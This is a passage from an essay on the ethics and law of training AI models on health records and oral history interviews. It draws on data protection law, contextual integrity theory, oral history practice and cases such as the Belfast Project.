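The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. A 2025 Act added Article 8A to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, and most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 8A GDPR Purpose limitation*, the new article begins with similar factors, including the link between the purposes and the relationship between the person and the organisation. It also favours research and archiving. But an organisation that relied on consent to collect the data will usually need new consent for a new purpose, which is close to what the waiver account of consent would require. The Act also defines scientific research so that commercial work can count, which is still an open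 question in the EU.

### The changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new article would allow organisations to process personal data for developing and running AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Under this existing legal basis, an organisation weighs its own aims against the interests of the people concerned. Many developers already rely on it for training, but whether the law allows this has been disputed.

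The exception would allow health data and other sensitive information in training data only if it was collected incidentally. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, if that was not technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A web crawl that happened to pick up the woman's account of her illness might therefore be lawful, but a company that set out to collect patient interviews could not use the exception.

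*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It argues that the new article would in effect assume that AI companies' interests outweigh everyone else's, even those of people who have never been their customers. It also argues that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply to all processing. Cornelißen reads the text more mildly and expects both the weighing of interests and the right to object to survive. The two disagree about how much the weighing would matter once the law had named AI development as a legitimate interest. If regulators kept to WP29's older view, a company would also have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one.

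The package would also define scientific research, which would help decide who can skip the compatibility test. Under the Commission's definition, research may also "further a commercial interest". Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes conflicting amendments in the European Parliament. Some would confirm that training AI can be research if it meets the general conditions, and others would exclude it. One of the two members leading the negotiations wants to follow an international definition of research and development, while the other would confine research to independent work in the public interest. An earlier draft from the Council of the EU also included independence and public benefit in the definition, and kept automatic compatibility for research that met it.

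None of this is law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate with the Council. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* in late November 2026, Science Europe was still asking for changes to the definition.

### The European Health Data Space and the Declaration of Helsinki

The EU's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for certain purposes, including training, testing and evaluating algorithms. For most kinds of data, these provisions apply from March 2029. A university or company will apply to a national body for a permit, stating what it wants to do. If the body agrees, the applicant will work on the data inside a secure system and take out only results that identify nobody. The regulation forbids some uses, including advertising and decisions that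 would raise people's insurance premiums.

Nobody will ask patients first, but they can opt out without giving a reason, although national law may override the opt-out for some important public purposes. This is probably the most complete attempt so far to replace consent with safeguards. It also avoids one of the difficulties the English Foresight project had, because the legislature has openly approved algorithm training as a purpose in advance. An opt-out is of little use to patients who have not heard of it, so much depends on how well each country publicises it.

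The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research, is not law, but it is stricter than the Common Rule. Under the 2024 revision, researchers must obtain consent to collect and store identifiable or re-identifiable data and to put it to foreseeable secondary uses. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, they may do secondary research on stored data only after an ethics committee approves it. A committee must also approve any database meant for many indefinite uses and monitor its use. Under the Common Rule, the American team could train on the de-identified clinic interviews with no review, but under the Declaration it would need consent or a committee's approval if anyone could work out who the patients were.

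### A duty to contribute

A lawful practice can still be wrong, so defenders of reuse without consent also need a moral argument. Porsdam Mann and colleagues offered one based on the duty of easy rescue, arguing that research brings large benefits and places a small burden on each patient. Ploug objected that research often does not rescue anyone.

A better argument starts from fairness. Patients who benefit from what doctors learned from other people's records, but let nobody learn from their own, take without giving back. In 2013 Faden and colleagues argued that everyone in a health care system, including patients, has some obligation to help improve it. Larson, Magnus and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that once doctors have used a scan to provide care, it has served its original purpose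 and becomes a kind of public good. In their view nobody owns it, and everyone who holds it must look after it for both the patient scanned and those who might benefit. They would not require consent where obtaining it is prohibitively costly or burdensome, provided strict ethical standards are in force.

This argument does not depend on any particular record saving anyone, so it survives Ploug's objection. But it applies only where people have benefited from the same practice. A heart patient may owe something to the next heart patient, but it is much less clear what the woman recorded in 1988 owes to the users of a chatbot. She may have enjoyed other people's recollections of the town, but she fulfilled any resulting obligation when she recorded her own.

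Müller (2022), in *Is There a Civic Duty to Support Medical AI Development by Sharing Electronic Health Records?*, rejects the main arguments for such a duty, even in medicine. Some rely on poor analogies or on premises that do not hold for medical AI, and some leave out serious risks in sharing the records and using the finished systems. The analogy with rescuing a drowning child looks weak here because a passer-by can see the child, but a patient does not know whether anyone will use the model or whether it will work as well for people like her as for others. Müller proposes that different groups have different responsibilities, depending on the circumstances. That seems right, and it allows for a modest duty on patients and much heavier ones on hospitals and developers.

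### Commercial and open-ended training

The case for a duty still holds when companies profit, since companies make most of the medicines that patients rely on. But profit weakens the argument from fairness, which assumes that the benefits return to the people who contributed. If a company obtains exclusive access to a hospital's scans and then charges more for its model than the hospital can afford, the patients receive nothing in return. Larson and colleagues accept this, and regard it as unethical for health care providers to sell access to clinical data for more than it costs to supply, especially on exclusive terms. So even their defence of training without consent would rule out much of the trade in medical data.

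US consent rules from the Department of Health and Human Services require researchers who collect blood or tissue to say, where appropriate, whether anyone may use it for commercial profit and whether the donor will share in that profit. The rules have no matching requirement for interviews or records, which are the material used to train language models.

Open-ended use is a bigger problem because it undermines the review itself. A committee can compare the risks and benefits of a model that reads chest scans, but it has much less information for judging a general model, which one customer may use to write recipes and another to screen job applicants. Under the Common Rule, boards also should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks, which stops them from blocking a study because they dislike what it might do to public policy. Applied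 to a general model, this restriction would exclude most of what could go wrong. A board could correctly find that the training itself carried minimal risk to the patients without considering what people would do with the model.

Defenders can answer that a committee can grant narrower permission, approving training for one purpose and requiring another review before anyone adapts the model for something else. A European permit will similarly be tied to a stated use. This answer works well for a hospital with a particular tool in mind, but not for a developer who wants to use the 1988 interview to train a general model, because that developer has no single purpose for a committee to review.

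### Conditions on the model, and a breach in New York

Custodians can also impose conditions on the finished model. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, gives approved researchers access to human genomic data under strict agreements. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a generative model trained on this data, including its weights, counts as a derivative of the data. Researchers may train one if NIH has approved the use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They may not enter the data into public AI tools.

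The agency is concerned that a model could disclose the data used to train it, and it made these restrictions a stopgap until it issued further guidance. Users agree to the restrictions in return for the data, so, unlike the Common Rule, they apply regardless of who funds the training, which is an important advantage. But outside scientists cannot test a model that its makers may not share, and a useful model may be lost when the project ends. Nobody goes back to the people whose genomes are in the collection, so they get confidentiality but no further say in how their data are used.

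Conditions of this kind work only if staff follow them. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people it did not name had put patient information into AI tools for radiology research. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that they did so without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. The information included medical record numbers, dates, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no names, addresses or Social Security numbers. It did not count as de-identified under HIPAA's standard checklist, which requires removing record numbers and exact dates as well as names.

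Weill Cornell had learned of the incident two months earlier, on 6 September. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and arranged more staff training, and Stempniak reports that it found no sign of misuse. A single case cannot show how often this happens. The institution did investigate and tell the public, but its safeguards had not kept the information out of the tools. Requiring new consent might not have kept it out either, since staff who disregard a privacy policy can also disregard a consent form.

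## The view that the norms of the original setting still apply

A patient who tells her doctor that she drinks too much expects him to tell a liver specialist but not her employer, and both of them understand this without a form. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, based her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on such expectations. In her account, information about people should be shared in ways that suit the setting it came from, and their privacy suffers when it is shared in other ways. A developer who wants to train a model on therapy notes would therefore have to ask how information is properly shared in therapy. A signature or a committee's approval might be part of the answer, but neither would settle it.

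### The parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public, such as street cameras and shopper cards, which mostly record things that are no secret. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each sphere of life has its own principles for distributing goods, so that money, for instance, should not buy a verdict in court. Nissenbaum applied this idea to information. Health care, education and friendship each have their own roles, activities and purposes, and their own norms about who may tell what to whom. Some of these norms are laws, but many are customs that people notice only when someone breaks them.

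Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, argued that privacy is a right to have information about oneself flow appropriately, rather than a right to control it or keep it from others. People want their information to reach the right places, and much of social life would stop if it did not.

To compare one flow of information with another, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each by five parameters:

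- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which it passes, such as in confidence, by sale, under a warrant or with the subject's consent.

The description has to name people by their roles, because "doctor" implies duties and training that "person A" does not. It also has to cover all five elements, because "a company receives health data" could describe a laboratory testing a blood sample or an advertiser looking for customers.

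In this theory, consent is one transmission principle among many, so, unlike in the new-consent view, sharing information can be acceptable without consent and wrong with it. A doctor may act properly in reporting an infectious disease to public health officials even if the patient objects, and a therapy app may act wrongly in selling transcripts even though the patient clicked "I agree". The theory also covers the neighbour in the 1988 interview, who signed nothing. People who tell their life stories talk about their neighbours, and the norms of life stories permit that within limits. The neighbour cannot veto the interview, but can still complain if someone takes the story well beyond those limits.

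### The 1988 interview, twice

The release form let people use the recording for scholarly and educational purposes. The comparison below starts with the reader the woman and her interviewer had in mind.

| Parameter | Interview to library reader | Library to training set to a stranger's question |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The library, acting on the woman's release form | The library's website, which the developer's software copies; then the developer, through its model |
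| Recipient | A historian, a school class or a curious local | The developer; then anyone who uses the model |
| Subject | The woman, her husband and the neighbour | The same three people, whom the user may never have heard of |
| Type of information | Her whole account, with her name and the date | The transcript as training text; then a repeated passage, an inference or a general statement |
| Transmission principle | The reader asks for the tape, uses it for study and cites it | The software takes whatever it can reach; then the developer's terms of service apply |

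Only the people the material is about stay the same. The library never decides to send the interview to the developer, and the developer has no interest in the woman.

A developer will object, as they would to the consent view, that the transcript was already public. Nissenbaum answers that calling information "public" leaves out too much about how it flows to settle the matter. A firm that records the contents of someone's trolley on every shopping trip is doing something different from ten shoppers who each glance into it on a different day. Court files put online reach different people, on different conditions, than the same files kept on paper in a courthouse. Likewise, a company that keeps a copy of every transcript on the site is a different recipient from many readers who are each curious about one or two tapes.

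The comparison only partly favours the woman. Public libraries do not ask readers why they want something, and many librarians would think the question improper. So a developer can argue that the norm in this setting is that anybody may read anything for any reason. That fairly describes who may read, but it leaves out the fidelity and citation that oral historians expect of readers afterwards. Few people would mind if a novelist fell short of this by lifting a phrase from the transcript, but trained models fall short of it routinely.

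The library had also changed the flow of information, before the developer did, by posting the transcript online. Bingo (2011), in *Of Provenance and Privacy*, applied the theory to archives and argued that a collection people consult on site carries less risk than the same collection freely available online. By that reasoning, posting the transcript needed its own justification, and it probably had one, because oral historians record people so that others will hear them.

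### How a change of norms can be justified

A departure from the norms is only a provisional breach. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, explain the nine steps in Nissenbaum's 2010 book for judging a new practice. In outline, the person judging it should:

1. describe the practice as flows of information;
2. identify the setting, the types of information and the purposes;
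3. identify the subjects, senders and recipients;
4. identify the transmission principles;
5. find the established norms and note where the practice departs from them;
6. treat any departure as a breach for the time being;
7. weigh the effects on people's interests and on values such as fairness and freedom;
8. consider how the practice affects the purposes and values of the setting itself;
9. recommend for or against it.

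The norms can change at steps 7 to 9. Kumar and colleagues observe that researchers in their field seldom reach these steps and mostly stop after comparing a flow with the norms.

The steps are for judging practices, so step 7 should compare the interests of everyone whose recorded words developers copy with those of everyone who gains from the models, rather than consider the 1988 interview alone. That one transcript adds almost nothing to a general model, and the woman loses nothing she could identify, though the neighbour might if the model repeated the gossip. Across the whole practice, the gains are large. The practice is harder to defend as fair, since developers charge for something built partly on what volunteers gave away for study.

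Step 8 is the distinctive step. Nissenbaum's own example is health care. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, change doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Confidentiality therefore serves medicine as well as the patient. Similarly, the worry in oral history is that narrators who expect a company to train a model on their words will leave out the illness and the neighbour, and later historians will have a duller record. Nobody can tell from the theory how many would do this, because that is a factual question. The step does help to distinguish between projects. A university that trains a model to study regional speech, and credits the collection, is doing something close to what the interview was for. A company building a general chatbot would have to show some benefit to oral history, or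 argue that benefits elsewhere outweigh the loss.

The same step is more favorable to Foresight, the English model trained on patient records, than the new-consent view was. Even if the pandemic purpose did not cover the work, predicting illness serves the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum accepts that those purposes can sometimes override a patient's own preferences, as when officials pool records to trace a disease. The GPs' point about trust still matters, because a project that made patients less candid would damage the setting it was meant to help.

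### When only the use changes

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own records, using its own computers, and nobody outside receives the records. Someone who looked only at senders, recipients, subjects and types of information would find no new flow, but a critic of secondary use would object to the change of purpose.

One remedy is to write the purpose into the transmission principle, so that patients give information on condition that staff use it for their care. Another is to add use as a sixth parameter. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to do this, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Her concern was that one company can buy another and acquire data that the two could not lawfully have exchanged. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, keep the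 five parameters but include purposes among the things that norms specify. With purpose included, the theory comes close to purpose limitation in European law, although the law starts from the purpose an organisation stated when it collected the data, while Nissenbaum starts from what people in that setting could expect.

### Information worked out from other information

Most of what a trained model produces is not a copy of anything. Nissenbaum's 2019 article deals with information that people derive from other information. She compares this to a food chain, in which higher-level facts are derived from lower-level ones. In a story she retells from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest remarks at a party that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest warmly and mentions having been his first confessor. Neither remark alone identifies the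 murderer, but anyone who hears both knows who it is. The retailer Target made similar inferences on a larger scale when it worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant.

Companies defend such inferences by arguing that they obtained the purchase records legitimately and that drawing conclusions is only thinking. Nissenbaum replies that this confuses what is possible with what is defensible. If the norms let a shop learn of a pregnancy only when the customer mentions it, the shop still violates them by inferring the pregnancy from her vitamin purchases. An inference needs its own assessment, based on its own recipient and type of information, whatever rules governed the facts used to make it.

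Sometimes the assessment should lead to tighter rules lower down. After bombers used ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that is harmless on a field, the US government proposed in 2011 to register people who bought it in quantity. Restrictions on Social Security numbers also tightened once people saw how thieves used them to steal identities.

A model trained on the 1988 interview might repeat the woman's sentences about her illness. The same information would then reach a new recipient, so the norms of the interview would apply to it directly. Or a user might describe a family from the town and ask whether a disease runs in it. The answer would be a medical inference about living people, so on Nissenbaum's argument the norms for medical information should govern it, however freely the woman talked on the tape. Far more often, the model would produce a sentence about how mills hired their workers,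 influenced very slightly by her and by many others. Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information, and that sentence is not about her or anyone she mentioned, so the theory gives her no grounds to complain about it. Any complaint would have to be about the copying of the interview.

Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to the weights. She admits the same difficulty with what she calls data primitives, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click or a bare satellite coordinate. Norms attach to meanings, and nobody has expectations about a pulse until someone interprets it as, for example, a search for syphilis. A weight is the product of a long calculation rather than raw material, but it raises the same problem, because no narrator has a view on what value it should take. Nissenbaum offers no full solution, but she proposes that the people who process data should open their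 methods to inspection, answer for the results, and bear the burden of proving that those results do no harm.

### Language models and the norms of language

Hannah Brown and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in 2022, in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They examined two technical protections: deleting names and numbers from the text before training, and differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single record affects the result. Both require someone to decide beforehand what counts as private or where a record begins and ends, which the paper argued can't be done for ordinary language. A secret need not contain a name, and if four friends discuss a fifth friend's divorce, limiting the influence of each friend's words does not hide the divorce. Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language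 models on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

Their case rested partly on the claim that models can't understand context, which is weaker now that models can discuss at length whether a remark was confidential. But that ability doesn't make it appropriate for a developer to have trained on the remark, and it is still hard to identify a secret in ordinary prose. Their rule clearly excludes therapy notes and clearly admits most of the NASA interviews in De Lima and Yang's collection. It is less helpful for the woman of 1988, who meant her words for the public but pictured people in a reading room.

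Later researchers used the theory to test what chatbots disclose and what AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, pass on to others. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine such works and argued that all of them misapplied it. They measured each against four tenets drawn from Nissenbaum's 2019 article:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
- Appropriate flows conform with privacy norms.
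- Five parameters define a flow.
- An assessment of interests, values and purposes determines whether the norms are legitimate.

Seven of the nine works specified all five parameters. Only one judged whether flows were appropriate, while the rest counted leaks of sensitive data, unnecessary sharing or breaches of regulations. All nine used laws or people's stated preferences in place of actual norms, and none assessed legitimacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Preferences can also be a poor guide to norms, since patients may dislike the reporting of infectious diseases even though it protects everyone.

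The criticism also matters for training data, although the nine works were about models in use. A developer does not show that training on a collection is appropriate by establishing that it is lawful to copy, as De Lima and Yang did, or by finding in a survey that most people do not mind. It is less clear what would show this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among experts, such as academics, government representatives and people from industry. The list omits narrators and patients, which is odd for a theory that begins with what people in a setting expect of one another.

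*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes secondary use as a recurring theme of that year's meeting on contextual integrity. Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss of Stanford presented a study of 52 research proposals that had gone through an ethics review at the university. Only 19 explicitly discussed privacy. Huang and Waeiss identified 23 distinct flows of information, 17 of which crossed from one setting to another, often through secondary use. The risks that researchers mentioned were often narrow ones about identifying people. The proposals came from one university, but they suggest that a change of setting does not reliably come up in a review unless somebody asks about it.

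### Norms that deserve to change

A theory that starts from existing norms can end up protecting bad ones. Nissenbaum accepts that rejecting every departure from them would make her theory exceedingly conservative, so she gives established norms only a presumption in their favour. She justifies the presumption by arguing that a lasting norm usually represents a settled compromise among people with different interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since practices often last because they suit the powerful, but she hopes steps 7 and 8 will expose such cases.

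Bingo's main example shows how much depends on those steps. Lord Kinross, a British travel writer, received many confessional letters, some of them from gay men who were still alive, and perhaps still hiding their sexuality, when archivists processed his papers. The norms of confession favour closing the letters, but the letters document lives that historians have largely missed, and the silence around those lives resulted from an unjust norm. Bingo does not think contextual integrity can resolve this on its own. Archiving private papers always moves them out of their original setting, so if every such move were wrong there would be few archives of private life. He uses the theory to find the risks but starts from a presumption of open access, so an archivist who wants to restrict a document has to justify doing so.

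The two presumptions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Archivists open papers so that people can read them and argue about what they mean, and that purpose has its own norms. A developer who trains on the Kinross letters can rely on the archivist's presumption only if they serve that purpose too.

Existing norms can also be recent and deliberately created. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University warned of "context gaming", in which organisations shape what users expect and then appeal to those expectations. If developers copy the web for long enough, people will come to expect it. Chatbot companies could then cite the norm they had created, and any objection to it would have to rest on the theory's later steps.

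### A practice with no settled norms

Perhaps nobody in 1988 had any norm about training a language model, in which case the table above compares the practice with a standard that was never meant for it. Audiences raised this difficulty when Nissenbaum presented the theory, pointing to practices with no reasonable precursor. She replied in 2019 that such practices can still be evaluated by describing the information flows and then considering interests, values and the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider now call a missing norm a "lacuna" and require the same evaluation for it as for a breach, so the novelty of the technique does not exempt a developer.

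The reply works, but it leaves the presumption with no established norm to favour. We are left weighing benefits against drawbacks, with an extra question about the setting. So it matters whether training on the interview breaches a norm or falls into a gap in the norms. It looks more like a breach when the developer copies the transcript for a purpose outside the release form, and more like a gap once the text has been used to set the model's weights.

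After the Obama White House proposed in 2012 that companies should respect the context in which people supply data, Nissenbaum argued in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that "context" has to mean a social domain such as health care or education. If it meant a company's platform or business model, the company would be writing the norms by which others judged it. A similar objection applies if a developer defends copying web pages by treating the technology industry, where such copying is normal, as the relevant context.

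The sociologist James Rule objected in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019) that the theory is ambiguous and does not lead to determinate results. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* adds that this ambiguity would favor companies in court. When a company and an aggrieved individual argue over what is customary and socially valuable, the company has more money and more practice at arguing. This is a good reason not to turn the theory directly into a legal test. Nissenbaum's burden of proof would help somewhat, because the person in the record would win if the arguments were evenly balanced. A clear rule, such as a ban on training with therapy transcripts, would help more, and the theory could still guide the people who write it.

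### One record, several settings

The information in the woman's interview came from a hospital, a marriage and conversation with a neighbour, and a library now holds all of it. Training sets mix material from different settings on a much larger scale. At the 2026 symposium, Jiunn-Tyng Yeh, Margot Hanley and Yan Shvartzshnaider discussed a model trained on data from several kinds of sleep sensor. They noted that medical models of this kind often combine data that people supplied for different purposes and under different consent rules. A model built to diagnose sleep problems might later help an insurer set premiums.

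Nissenbaum's 2019 article gives no rule for deciding which setting prevails. It helps to trace each piece of information separately. Patients may tell whomever they like about their own health, so when the woman described her illness to the interviewer, the norms of oral history replaced those of the hospital. The neighbour made no such choice. If the story about the neighbour was a confidence between friends, the woman broke that confidence by repeating the story, and the library and the developer each extended the breach.

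Sorting a collection passage by passage would take more time than most archives have, let alone a developer with billions of pages. Bingo suggests a quicker way: looking at the relationships behind the records. An archivist can ask a donor whether the person who kept the papers was anyone's confidant or settled family disputes, then review those files more closely than the rest. Developers could similarly set aside material from therapy, confession or legal advice before looking at any of the text. This would miss the neighbour, whose story lies in the middle of an otherwise ordinary interview.

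Other scholars want a moral minimum that holds in every setting. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a proposal by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin, who would count a flow of information as unjust if it pushed anyone below a basic threshold of human functioning, such as bodily health or the ability to live among others with dignity. No benefit elsewhere could make up for that. The rule would protect a man whose letter to Kinross could still expose him, whichever setting's norms applied to the letter. Training on most of the interviews in a town library would leave people well above the threshold, so the rule would not settle the disagreement about whether to do it.

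## The view that narrators and communities keep a say

Nissenbaum wants developers to work out what people in a setting could expect. Oral historians can often do something simpler and ask the narrator. An interviewer may visit someone several times before recording her, send her the transcript to correct, and invite her to the exhibition years later. Many in the field treat consent as part of that relationship and expect to renew it when circumstances change. On this view, a narrator should still have a say when somebody proposes to train a model on her interview, whatever she signed at the time, and her community may have a say too.

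On this view, narrators keep a say because they and the interviewer make the interview together. A life story is shaped by the interviewer's questions and by who the narrator thinks is listening, whereas a patient's blood exists before a researcher arrives. If the two made the interview on a shared understanding, neither they nor anyone they give it to can simply drop that understanding. A sceptic will reply that authors and editors also make books together, yet authors have no say in who reads them. The profession's rules give some support to both sides.

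### What the profession asks

Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Core Principles* (2018, reissued in 2025), consent and engagement continue from the first meeting to the finished products. Narrator and interviewer may renegotiate their terms, and the interviewer's responsibilities go beyond the law. Under the document's definition of oral history, people can use an archived interview beyond its initial purpose "with the permission of both the interviewer and narrator". The association probably means the permission people give when they sign the release, since historians do not usually write to narrators before quoting a deposited interview. Read literally, though, the definition would require a developer to ask both the woman from 1988 and her interviewer.

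The Oral History Association's statement on ethics is easier for developers to accept. It requires that narrators be warned that people may use an accessible interview in any number of ways. Its examples are books, exhibitions, school lessons and performances, including ballet and opera, and AI is not among them. In every example, a person listens to the story and makes something from it, so a narrator who has heard the list knows that the range of uses is wide but may not realise that it includes training AI models. Warning narrators about a use is also different from asking their permission, and hearing the warning does not amount to consent.

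In return for accepting that risk, the narrator has real power over the interview before its release and can decline to release it at all. Archivists should record who spoke, when and where, describe the interview in a way that respects her privacy, and learn enough about libel and privacy law to protect her from legal trouble. The association also asks later users for honesty and respect, but as a professional body it can't enforce this.

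### What a release form transfers

The association regards the narrator as the first owner of the copyright in the recording. If she assigns it to the library, the library gains the right to copy, publish and adapt the interview and to license others to do so. The library, and no longer the narrator, can then sue a developer for copying the transcript or sell the developer a licence.

Under American law, an author who has signed away a copyright since 1978 can generally reclaim it after thirty-five years, or forty in some cases, by serving notice in time. The woman of 1988 would be close to one of those dates, but a court would have to agree that she was the author of her own words. Few narrators know about this right, and using it would not remove her words from a model already trained on them.

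Copyright does not settle whether a use is faithful to what she meant, whether the library should tell her about it, or what anyone owes the neighbour. These remain moral questions for the custodian, who can easily forget them once the form is signed. In the Oral History Association's *Guidelines for Social Justice Oral History Work* (2022), a task force on work with vulnerable communities objected that the standard deed treats a story as something to give away and lets the recipient decide what a "gift" means. It recommended shared copyright, terms that both sides write together, and what one member, Amaka Okechukwu, called rolling consent. Under rolling consent, the archive goes back to the narrator when someone proposes a use outside her original understanding, including a technical one that nobody had explained to her, and training a model would plainly qualify.

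People do change their minds about what they share in interviews. *Accelerating Innovation* (Boyd, 2024), the text of a 2021 lecture, lists problems that staff at the University of Kentucky's oral history center found in one year of indexing interviews. One narrator had revealed being HIV-positive and regretted it years later. A release form binds that person to a decision made on one afternoon, and rolling consent would let them reconsider it.

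It would also make a lot of work, since Boyd's center already held 15,000 interviews and was taking in more than 700 a year. Rolling consent is most useful when the custodian can still act on the answer. A library can take a transcript off its website or out of a retrieval system the week a narrator asks, but a developer cannot do the same with a model's weights. For training, then, someone has to ask the narrator once, beforehand.

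### The Belfast Project

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College sponsored interviews with former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the Belfast Project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former IRA member, interviewed the republicans. The narrators wanted secrecy because they could have been prosecuted or killed for talking. The agreement they signed kept each interview closed until the narrator's death, unless the narrator approved an earlier use in writing. It included the words "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". Moloney's contract with the college had called for guarantees only "to the extent American law allows", but the narrators' agreement did not include that qualification.

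In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two narrators who had died. Press reports that year suggested that another narrator, Dolours Price, had talked on tape about Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and killed in 1972. The British authorities asked for the recordings under a legal assistance treaty, and in 2011 the US government served subpoenas on the college. The college handed over the interviews of one of the dead narrators and fought to withhold the rest, but a federal judge ordered it to comply. Moloney and McIntyre brought their own challenge and lost on appeal in 2012. The appeals court relied on a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that a reporter's promise to a source does not excuse withholding evidence from a grand jury. In 2013 the appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to surrender from 85 to 11, because the others had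 nothing to do with the killing.

Prosecutors in Belfast then tried to use the tapes against Ivor Bell, whom they accused of encouraging the murder. In 2019 the judge refused to admit them because he thought they were unreliable, partly because narrators who believed nobody would hear the tapes in their lifetimes had been free to lie and settle scores as well as to tell the truth. So the promise failed to protect the narrators and also made the tapes weaker evidence of what happened.

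The association's task force concludes from the case that a state can overpower an archive, and that the danger extends to everyone who knew, worked with or lived near the narrator. Its guidelines tell oral historians to explain to narrators that they have no special legal privilege and that an archive must obey a subpoena. Boston College could have done this, and should have accepted that some narrators would then have refused to talk.

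An archive that promises no model will ever train on an interview, and then posts the interview on the open web, repeats Boston College's mistake. It can promise to refuse licences, to block the software that copies web pages, or to keep the recording offline, but it cannot control what strangers do with a public page. The comparison fails when a library licenses its collection to a developer after promising not to. A court forced Boston College to break its word, but usually nobody forces a library to do so.

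### The argument among oral historians in 2026

The Oral History Association's *February 2026 OHA Newsletter* (2026) announced three articles on AI in the spring issue of its journal, the *Oral History Review*. They included a roundtable with a main essay, "Oral History Is Not Just Data", on strengthening humanistic practice now that AI has arrived. Boyd responded with a piece on whether AI could make access to archived interviews more ethical, and Louwerse and Smith (2026) wrote about generative AI and labour in *Roundtable Response 3*.

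Oral historians had already been having this argument, and the programme of a July 2024 symposium, the Oral History Association's *AI in OH* (2024), summarises several versions of it. Mary Larson, a former president of the association, said that her colleagues had spent decades adding context to interviews, first by releasing audio with the transcripts, then video, then websites with background material. She asked whether putting interviews into large language models would undo that work. Crystal Mun-hye Baik held that how people care for a story depends on the relationships through which it was told, and Katrina Srigley warned that AI extends colonial violence and erasure. Jane Collings, who had spent her career recording overlooked people, wondered whether archivists might one day prefer to keep such voices unheard so that AI could not reduce them to a single bland narrative.

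The word "just" matters in the essay's title, because an interview can be data as well. Historians have always counted things in interviews, such as how many mill workers mention a strike. They fear losing the knowledge of who was asking and why, without which a reader may badly misjudge an answer. In *New article on using AI to organize and curate large collections*, Pandza draws on five years of projects, including the Obama Presidency Oral History, to argue that computational methods can deepen close engagement with testimony. He and Larson are mostly talking about different things. An archivist who runs software over a collection still has the collection and its context and can go back to the tape, but someone who trains a general model on it passes on none of that to the model's users.

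Boyd's position is between these two. His system, SpeakEZ, transcribes recordings, labels the speakers and picks out names and themes. According to the University of Kentucky, it also flags topics that staff might need to censor before release. A proposal published by NCPH, the American public historians' association, gives defamation, racism and abuse as examples.

Boyd's 2021 lecture helps explain why he closed the system to machine learning. In 2008 the center reported two or three hundred uses of its interviews a year, but in 2020 people opened interviews online 213,000 times. Details that had been harmless when the interviews sat on a shelf had become risky. Boyd showed that a search for "maiden name", "elementary school" and "best friend" could turn up the answers to a narrator's bank security questions within seconds. He thought that what interviewers called informed consent was far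 from adequate for what was coming, and asked what would happen when AI bots began to copy the collections.

Another reason for closing this particular system is that a tool that looks for sensitive passages has to process interviews before anyone has removed those passages. If its makers also trained a model on what it processed, the narrator's right to delete a passage would come too late to be much use.

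### The Joel Buchanan Archive

The people who stand to gain from the training may be the narrators' own families and neighbours. The Joel Buchanan Archive at the University of Florida holds more than 700 interviews with Black elders in Florida and the Gulf South, from projects that go back to the 1970s. Many of the narrators took part in the civil rights movement. *A Meeting of Two Worlds* (Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes how oral historians and linguists at the university are preparing some of these interviews as training data, so that speech technology will recognise African American speakers better.

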